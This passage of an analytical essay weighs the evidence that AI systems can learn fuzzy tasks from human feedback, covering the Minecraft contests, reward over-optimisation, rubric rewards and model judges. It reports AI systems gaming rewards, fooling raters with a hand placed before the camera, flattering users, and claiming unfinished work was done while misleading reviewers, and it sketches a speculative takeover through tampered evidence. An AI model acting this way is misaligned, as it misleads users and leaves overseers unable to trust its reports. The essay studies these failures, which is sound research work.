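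A sceptic can make a strong case from the contests. Hybrids with a good deal of hand-written code won both years, although the organisers had designed the tasks to resist hand-coding. Shah and colleagues had expected good results to require better methods of learning from feedback, yet the two prize-winning entries that learned from preferences did no better than simple imitation. KAIROS even tried both approaches, and came first with the hybrid and ninth with the preference method. (The field and the starting models had changed in between, so this isn't a controlled comparison.)

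One reply is that the winners also depended on human feedback, since labels and demonstrations both give information about what people want. Goecks and colleagues describe the labels for their classifier as human feedback. This reply is fair, but the proposal defines feedback so broadly that a script for building a wall could also count, because it tells the agent what its designer wants. If every entry counts as learning from feedback, no result could have been evidence against the proposal.

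The winning teams wrote code for procedures they could spell out, such as putting up a wall, and used labelled images for things they could recognise but not define, such as a cave or a good flat site. This supports the claim that people can teach by example what they can't put into a rule. It also suggests that parts of many fuzzy tasks can be specified precisely, and that a sensible engineer will write code for those parts.

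The scripts also differ from the written rewards warned against in step 2. A reward function scores a result and leaves the agent to find a way of achieving it. GoUp's building scripts specified the agent's actions, so there was no score for it to exploit. None of the leading entries in either year trained on a hand-written reward function. The closest thing to one, NotYourRL's labelling rule, didn't work.

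Written rewards have gone wrong elsewhere in Minecraft. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), researchers who trained VPT further with a reward for making tools found that it exploited a glitch that earned the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable one. The problem did not arise when they started from a version of VPT trained with a focus on the first few minutes of human games, when people normally make crafting tables. So the contests barely change the case for step 2. They count more against step 5, because they show that a developer who gives up on writing a reward can sometimes program the behaviour instead.

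The better defence of preference learning is that the competitions barely tested it. When the organisers retrained the leading agents to check them, they allowed at most four days of computing and ten hours of live feedback for all four tasks together. In 2022 the computing was done on a single graphics card of a type that was already about eight years old. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters compared about 1,000 pairs of short clips an hour. At that rate, two and a half hours of feedback per task would allow some 2,500 comparisons, less than half of what the researchers used for each Atari game. The contest's own raters, who watched whole attempts and answered several questions, spent more than five minutes on each comparison. At that pace, ten hours would allow about 110 comparisons across all four tasks.

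The limit on live feedback did not cover labels that teams collected beforehand, such as the 82,000 in KAIROS's first entry. The rules therefore made it much easier to use a lot of human labour to train a classifier than to train a reward model. With 100 times as much live feedback, a different team might have won, but nobody has run such a contest.

Low scores also don't show whether an agent failed to learn what people wanted or learned it but couldn't do it. An agent that knew what a village house should look like but couldn't place a block would score no better than one that didn't know. Some of the failures look like a lack of skill. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the 2022 baseline's trouble with long plans to its short memory. In 2021, adding a memory to the agent let obsidian stay near its new waterfall and finish, instead of wandering off.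 Learning preferences better would not have fixed a problem like that. For step 4, then, the contests are fairly good evidence that the methods of 2021 and 2022 couldn't do these tasks well, but weak evidence about whether human feedback was the reason.

Shah and colleagues suspect that the lack of a score also put some people off, because it was hard to judge whether a change to an agent had made it better. Only about five teams in 2021 did more than modify the baseline. A public leaderboard was supposed to help by letting volunteers compare agents during the contest, but it had too few judgments to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. A developer who relies on human judgment needs it throughout the work, not only at the end.

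The organisers had a specification problem of their own, because they wanted research on learning from human feedback but awarded the main prizes for performance on the tasks. Milani and colleagues observe that entrants in such contests can usually place high on the leaderboard without really following the intent. Strict rules on methods were one possible remedy, but someone would have had to police the line between allowed and forbidden methods. The organisers instead allowed all methods and set aside $5,000 for interesting research, compared with $14,000 for the top three places. In 2022, KAIROS followed the intent and received a research prize for an agent that finished below the baseline. GoUp won the $7,000 first prize, since the raters saw only videos and had no reason to mark down a house built by a script.

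## Objection: feedback rewards approval, not what people want

The raters in the Minecraft contests saw only videos, so an agent trained on their choices would have learned to make videos that raters like, which is usually close to doing the task well but not the same. Critics of step 4 make the same complaint about learning from human feedback in general. A reward model is one more proxy. It stands in for people's approval, which itself stands in for what they want, and training can exploit either gap. A more philosophical worry is that no amount of observed behaviour could ever settle what people want.

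### How over-optimisation unfolds

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse while their predicted scores rose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to rate outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised replies against the small models and used the large one to check whether the replies were actually improving.

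The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*. A language model writes $n$ replies to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As $n$ grows, the chosen replies drift further from what the language model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this drift with the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and wrote $d$ for its square root. The value of $d$ is 0 for a single reply and about 3.2 for 60,000 replies, the most they tried.

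True quality, as the large model scored it, followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ is how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ is how quickly the reward model's mistakes catch up. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Drift $d$ | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

Quality peaks at $d = 5$. By $d = 10$ the improvement is gone, and beyond that the replies are worse than they were before optimisation. The peak is at $a/2b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the value of $d$ at the peak and the improvement there. Larger reward models did have a smaller $b$. (The numbers in the table were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Reaching $d = 5$ with best-of-n would take about 200 billion replies.) Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with the formula $d(a - b \log d)$, but over a much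 larger range of drift.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls when optimisation produces replies unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout its training data, so it keeps giving them higher scores even when the extra words no longer help. Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. They let some replies score well by luck, so quality rises less than the scores suggest, but it still rises. If luck and quality contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the gain is real.

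A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same drift as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, because the larger model didn't over-optimise any sooner. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose.

The same pattern appears in recent training runs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model to grade its answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, the cheap grader and a stronger one marked the same answers to questions from a different test. Both graders' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 22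 points from its peak. Generous marking by the cheap grader could explain its higher scores, but not the fall in the stronger grader's scores. No person rated any of these answers, so the result is about proxies in general, not human feedback in particular.

The same problem occurs when developers train directly on people's choices, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods surprisingly well.

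Over-optimisation isn't inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kind of output that training is moving towards.

### Stopping early and asking again

One obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak. The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model does roughly this. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given amount of drift, true quality was about the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty only made training settle sooner. (They add that this result may depend on their particular settings.)

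To find the peak, a developer needs a better judge than the one used for training. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one, which is affordable for an occasional check but not for every answer. Ye and Benton used their simulated expert in the same way. The better judge can also miss problems. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even strong graders using written criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without the criteria preferred the original model's.

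The other remedy is to collect fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. If a developer covers the same total drift in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, true quality should be $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single round. Going from one round to four would then help as much as going from four to sixteen. They assumed that every round behaves like the first, but had not tested this.

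Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a large reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, heavy training made true quality collapse. By the fourth, the policy could drift just as far without its quality collapsing. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained at the end with every method they tried. Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from the original model each round worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version had trouble recovering. The models being trained were small, with at most 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

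Over-optimisation therefore looks manageable, provided somebody can give a correct verdict when the developer asks for one. In the experiments by Gao and by Wolf, the simulated rater was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, such as when a rater chooses something that only looks right.

### When the rater is fooled

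Some of the earliest work on learning from comparisons rewarded behavior that only looked right to the raters. OpenAI's post about the backflip describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The reward model had correctly learned what raters approved of, so new comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene as a visual aid for the raters.

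A robot hand in front of a ball is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but wrong answers to difficult questions may be harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes models better at convincing people than at being right. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Readers had three minutes to decide whether the model was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it.

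Training made people approve of the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. People also became worse at catching mistakes. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. For wrong answers about the passages, the figure rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote and were harder to read than those written before training.

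These widely cited results have a serious problem. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the code behind the results cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model didn't have enough information to work out the answer. The reward model saw the question and the argument but none of the passage, so it could not tell a correct argument from a merely plausible one. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and accuracy disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human readers. They also don't dispute that training on approval can give models an incentive to mislead people.

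Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that truncating long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long article.

The critique seems right that this was a poor test of ordinary RLHF, since a developer who wants correct answers about a passage can provide the passage. The experiment does illustrate how training goes when neither the model nor the judge has the facts. The model can't earn more reward by being right, so it learns to be persuasive. This is relevant to tasks on which nobody has anything like the full passage, but it is weak evidence of how often models learn to mislead people under better conditions.

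### Flattery and overselling

Better evidence comes from a product that people were using. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's answers were aimed at pleasing users, through flattery but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*.

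The update added a reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

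This episode fits the objection well, because the users' approval was real and the model was still not what OpenAI wanted to give them. It also matters a lot who gives the feedback. A paid rater comparing two replies to a stranger has less reason to enjoy flattery than a user rating a reply to their own question, because the user is the one being flattered. People noticed the problem within days. The testers' doubts and the reaction after the release were also human feedback, in the broad sense of the 2021 proposal, and they were better evidence than the thumbs ratings.

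In 2026 the complaints were more about models exaggerating what they had achieved. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the trickier parts of a task, said they had finished, and played down or didn't mention what was missing. This happened mostly on work that is hard to check with a program. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped, but the write-up sometimes misled the reviewer too. Runs in which the model cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs in which it made more progress.

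Greenblatt suspects the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If a grader rarely notices a missing piece but always notices a failed one, a model scores better by leaving the piece out and not mentioning it. This is plausible, but Greenblatt had no access to the training. The post also describes one researcher's experience, on tasks chosen to be near the limit of what the models could do. Some measurements are consistent with the post's observations. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

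### Working out what the rater believed

A developer who knows how raters are mistaken may be able to correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. When a rater praises the robot hand for a grasp that never took place, the system should conclude that grasping is good, not that holding a hand in front of a ball is good.

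They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The true value of some behaviour $\xi$ and the mark a rater gives after observing $o$ are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

where $R_\omega$ is how much the rater values feature $\omega$, $\lambda_\omega$ is how far the feature is really present, and $\epsilon_\omega$ is how far the rater believes it is present.

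Suppose a rater cares about two things, a grasp and a smooth movement. One clip looks to the rater like a jerky grasp and gets 10 points. Another looks like a smooth grasp and gets 12, so the rater must value a grasp at 10 and smoothness at 2. If the first clip actually shows a jerky hand in front of the ball, with no grasp, its true value is 0, but an ordinary reward model would learn to give it 10.

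This works only if the clips are varied enough. If every clip looked like a smooth grasp, the system could learn that the two features are worth 12 points together, but not how many points each is worth. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when weighted combinations of the rater's beliefs about the observations can reproduce every combination of features that could really occur.

It is harder to find out what raters believe. An earlier paper by Lang and colleagues (2024) represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real person. Features are more manageable, but a developer doesn't have a list of the features people care about either. Lang and Forré suggest that a large pre-trained model might supply a good enough substitute, but this is a preliminary idea that they don't test. The method would be most useful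 when a developer knows in general why raters make mistakes, for example because the camera hides depth, but can't check every clip and tell the rater when the hand has missed the ball.

The more direct approach is to help raters judge better in the first place, as the white lines did. For example, researchers have proposed having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge, or breaking a task into parts that people can check more easily.

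### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Even raters who see everything clearly may not reveal what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions, and an observer sees only the actions.

Suppose Anna takes an umbrella whenever it rains. She might want to stay dry and act sensibly. She might want to get soaked but be so irrational that she always does whatever serves her goal worst. Or she might have no preference and carry the umbrella out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Asking her won't either, because her answer is more behaviour that each explanation can account for.

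The formula from Jeon and colleagues has the same ambiguity. With rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 for two waterfalls and $\beta = 1$, it predicts that a rater will choose the first with probability 0.73. It makes the same prediction with rewards of −2.0 and −1.0 and $\beta = -1$, which describe a rater who thinks the first waterfall is worse and tends to pick the worse one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these accounts by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do with rival explanations. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so the irrational Anna is about as simple as the sensible one. A realistic account of a person is more complex than one that says they want to do exactly what they do, because it has to describe all their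 particular biases.

This shows that a system needs some assumptions about people that it can't learn from their behaviour alone. These assumptions can be modest. Most methods for learning from feedback already assume that $\beta$ is positive, which means people tend to choose what they think is better. This rules out the perfectly irrational rater. Some researchers also build in specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate these along with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions.

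The choice between such assumptions can still matter a lot. Suppose someone watches football clips until two in the morning every night. If a recommender system treats all mistakes as random, it will infer that this person prefers football to sleep. If it treats people as giving too much weight to the next few minutes, it may infer that they would rather be in bed. The clips they watch fit both conclusions. The philosophical result barely weakens step 4 for waterfalls and summaries, where hardly anyone doubts that raters tend to choose what they like. It is more of a problem for systems meant to do what is good for their users, because somebody has to decide which of the users' habits are mistakes.

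### When nobody can reliably judge the work

Most of these remedies need a person or other trusted judge who can at least sometimes tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training directly on human feedback is not enough for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because even experts may approve of work that is wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues' main example is a plan to have AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next generation of AI is safe. The agents would run experiments, and people would combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues think this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research.

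Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also go wrong in ways that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for hidden goals, which could alert the model being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people have time to check, and eventually some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

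The results can be misleading even when each paper reports its own uncertainty accurately. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and can be wrong only if it is false, the chance is 20%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may find it hard to tell which ones.

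Science usually corrects such mistakes eventually, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that for a very capable AI system the correction could come only after it is deployed. New feedback wouldn't solve this if the new reviewers had the same blind spots as the old ones. Breaking the work into smaller questions should help as long as each one is easier to judge than the whole. But some of them would still be hard to judge, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another, and no existing method combines answers well when their errors are related. The other option is to train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, but it is hard to confirm that it has.

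Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Their argument also doesn't affect most everyday uses of human feedback, since people can judge a summary quite well and can tolerate an occasional bad one. But it does limit step 4, because a system can learn only what the feedback reveals, and on some important tasks experts may not know that their feedback is wrong.

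A more alarming version of this worry is that training on human feedback, which is supposed to keep AI systems under control, might instead mislead people into believing that they are in control. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a 2019 post by Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on the backflip. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes how overselling might lead to an AI takeover. Models could learn to pursue the appearance of success over longer and longer periods, and eventually tamper with the evidence that people would use to judge them later. This scenario is far more speculative than the overselling Greenblatt has seen so far. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that, within a year, the problems already seen will be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, but expects similar ones to persist on tasks where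 human experts often disagree.

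## Objection: written criteria and automatic checks can replace human feedback

Even if people can teach a system a fuzzy task, a developer might get the same result more cheaply some other way. Step 5, that developers should train on human feedback, therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, and they are much better than they were in 2021. A program can mark the parts of a task with a definite answer, and a language model can mark the rest against written criteria. Some researchers hope to go further and prove mathematically that a system is safe.

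### Rewards from an automatic check

To train with verifiable rewards, a developer collects problems that a program can mark, lets the model attempt each one several times, and rewards the attempts that pass. A widely used method called GRPO then compares the attempts with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt, or away from it if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose a model tries an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, without anyone having to read the attempts.

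Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, credit such rewards with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and give the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is easy to see why they work so well there. The check costs almost nothing to repeat, so a model can practise on a huge number of attempts. An answer key also stays correct as the model improves, whereas a reward model needs new comparisons once the outputs become unfamiliar. And a proof checker can mark proofs that its developers couldn't have found. (Tests of computer code are less reliable, since agents can pass them without doing the job.)

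The method needs something definite to check. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard wanted to train a model to reword questions so that a search system finds the right documents. In finance, judging a rewording can require an expert who knows the regulations and the company's own terminology.

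They also point out that a model learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards when every attempt gets the same mark. If a model succeeds one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that every attempt in a group of eight will fail. In their experiment, a pass-or-fail check gave the attempts different marks in only 6.5% of groups. A reward with finer gradations raised this to 44% and improved the search results by up to 6% on one standard measure.

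Many tasks can be partly checked by a program. A question about a chart may have one correct number as its answer, while the quality of the explanation needs judgement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, split each task into criteria, used a program to check those it could, and gave the rest to a language model. Across 15 tests of image understanding, their model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than one trained on verifiable rewards alone. The sceptic is therefore right that developers can automate more of the marking than the word "fuzzy" suggests. But the gain was small, and most of the tasks had a correct answer, so the result is little evidence about tasks such as writing poems.

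### From a rubric to a reward

The written list of criteria is a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing, where a rubric turns a teacher's sense of what makes good work into standards that another teacher could apply. In its simplest form, each criterion is a yes-or-no question with a weight. Li and colleagues calculate the reward as

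$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

For example, suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-year-old's fever. A short rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Who checks | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Language model | Yes | No |
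| Says not to give the child aspirin | 4 | Language model | No | Yes |
| Suggests plenty to drink | 2 | Language model | Yes | Yes |
| Is under 200 words | 1 | Program | Yes | Yes |

Reply A gets 8 points out of 12, a reward of 0.67, and reply B gets 7, a reward of 0.58. Training would favour replies like A. If the rubric's writer had given aspirin 5 points and the warning signs 4, training would favour replies like B.

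A weighted sum also lets a reply make up for a dangerous omission by being short and mentioning drinks. Yu and colleagues deal with this by marking some criteria as essential and giving no reward to a reply that fails any of them. If the warning signs and the aspirin are both essential, A and B both get zero. A doctor would probably want this, but somebody has to decide which criteria are essential.

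A model can game a rubric as it can any other proxy. Yu and colleagues explain that a grader's mistakes only add noise to the scores in an ordinary test, but in reinforcement learning a systematic mistake becomes an incentive. A reply could list the warning signs and then tell the parent to ignore them. A grader that only looked for the list would still award the 5 points, and training would encourage more replies of that kind. A weaker grader's score could therefore keep rising while a stronger grader's fell, as in the over-optimisation experiments.

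Yu and colleagues partly address this problem by withholding information from the grader. When a program will check the final answer, a language model first finds that answer in the reply. They hide the correct answer from this model, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the reply. They also hide the picture from the model that judges the explanation, which might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit the reply with something it never stated. In their audits, these precautions and the automatic checks made graders less likely to pass bad answers.

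### Rubrics that models write

Paying experts to write thousands of rubrics is expensive, so Li and colleagues used language models to write them. Their dataset, RubricHub, has rubrics for about 110,000 questions. The medicine and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each. Several models suggest criteria, and another merges the suggestions. A model then compares two excellent answers and adds criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, a vague criterion such as "the code is correct" might become "the code handles this particular awkward case quickly".

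Li and colleagues used these rubrics to train a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which scored 69.3 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The version that Qwen's developers had trained from the same base model scored 46.7, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 67.2.

HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, which the small model was trained to satisfy, so this result doesn't mean that it gives better medical advice than GPT-5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, the small model scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. Qwen's own version is a fairer comparison, and the rubric-trained model did better than it on all nine tests. But not all of that improvement comes from using rubrics as a reward, because the model was first trained to imitate high-scoring answers from several other models.

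### Rubrics against a reward model

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, made a cleaner comparison by training the same starting model on the same data with three different rewards: a conventional reward model that gives each reply a single score, a rubric that marks each reply alone, and a rubric that compares two replies. To apply the comparative rubric, a language model identifies how the replies differ, writes criteria about those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. With the two fever replies, it would ignore the advice about drinks, which both contain, and focus on the warning signs and the aspirin.

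| Reward used in training | Average of five tests | JudgeMark-v2 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 68.4 | 43.8 | 74.6 |
| Rubric, one reply at a time | 69.4 | 49.4 | 74.4 |
| Rubric, two replies compared | 71.3 | 54.4 | 75.6 |

The rubric that compares replies won by about three points. Most of this lead came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. On the other four tests the lead was about one point, and the simpler rubric had no lead. The experiment suggests that a rubric can replace a reward model without loss, but it isn't strong evidence that people would prefer the results, because people didn't rate the trained model's replies in any of the five tests.

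Human choices also shaped the rubric. The language model follows a written guide on how to choose and weigh criteria. Experts drafted the guide, then a search program tried many small edits and kept those that brought the verdicts closer to about 2,000 human choices between pairs of replies. This raised the judge's accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7% on one collection of test pairs. For specialised subjects, experts also approve changes to the guide.

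The method needs less feedback than before. Using the guide, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters averaged 82.6% on four such collections. A reward model built on the same base model but trained on 26 million preference pairs averaged 77.6%.

Other methods from 2026 rely on preferences or expert marks in a similar way:

- Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about 100 rewordings and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, and checked a language model's marks against the experts' before using them in training.
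- Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Both earn a reward when the verdict matches a recorded preference, so a good rubric is by definition one that predicts preferences.
- *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from pairs of pictures with a known preference. A model writes criteria to explain each choice, and the method discards criteria that don't lead back to the same choice.

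With criteria from the last method, GPT-5's agreement with people's choices between pictures rose from 72.4% to 76.1%. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that the model had already learned roughly what people like but needed criteria to apply it. If so, a few examples can be enough because the model has already learned so much from people. That would also explain why the guide works so well with only 2,000 choices.

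### Constitutions and model specifications

Some developers write general principles for everything a model does instead of a separate rubric for each question. Anthropic took this approach in Constitutional AI, a method it introduced in 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, as they use human choices in RLHF. In the original experiments, the AI's choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

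OpenAI calls its own document the Model Spec. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains models on examples in which a model reasons about the relevant written policy before answering. A second model with access to the policy then helps score further answers. Anthropic has said that Claude itself uses its constitution to produce training examples and rank possible replies.

A written principle is evidence of what the developer wants, so it counts as feedback in Shah and colleagues' broad sense. It saves a great deal of labour, since the developer can revise a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of new ratings. But the paragraph usually contains words such as "harmful" or "honest", and the model has to apply them to cases the developer never considered, using what it has learned from human writing and earlier training. The developer still has to look at what the model does to find out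 whether it applies the principle as intended.

### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a more demanding alternative, in which AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee depends on three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is accurate, and produces a proof that others can inspect.

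This could work well for a factory robot that must never move quickly when somebody is within a metre. Engineers can measure speed and distance, and the proof would cover situations that nobody had tested. It is much harder if the specification says that a system must do no harm. A surgeon cuts people open, and a doctor may upset a patient with an accurate diagnosis. The verifier can't check for harm until someone has defined it in terms of the world model, which is the problem of step 1 again.

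One option is to prove something narrower, such as that a system never releases a chemical from a fixed list. Another is to learn a definition of harm from people's judgments, but then the guarantee applies to the learned definition, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that specifications are a major technical challenge and don't claim that anyone has a formula for harm.

The guarantees they propose are also meant to rule out unacceptable outcomes, whereas most human feedback, such as ratings of summaries, is meant to improve outputs, so a developer could reasonably want both.

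### How well models judge

If a language model applies the criteria, the results depend heavily on its judgement. Li and colleagues trained the same model with several graders. The model scored 60.3 on HealthBench when trained with the smallest grader and about 66 with each of the two largest.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested model judges on a much harder task, choosing the better of two research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% of the time afterwards on judgments they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the strongly held preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

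On these pairs, another researcher would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others scored near chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on those tests had not brought much progress on this one.

The exact numbers are only a rough guide. With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. The human figure is also approximate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had used little computation and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also scored higher,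 at 69%, on 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions.

A more basic limitation is that the test uses the researchers' opinions as the correct answers. If a model gave a better answer than the researchers did, the test would mark it wrong. Baig and colleagues accept this because they see no other way to test models on the tasks that are hardest to verify.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics that people went on to study but much worse at finding concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know who had written each proposal rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on likelihood of success. A judge that gave too much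 weight to presentation would therefore tend to overrate the AI proposals.

The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results against a rubric. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65% on average. In a later report for Epoch, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

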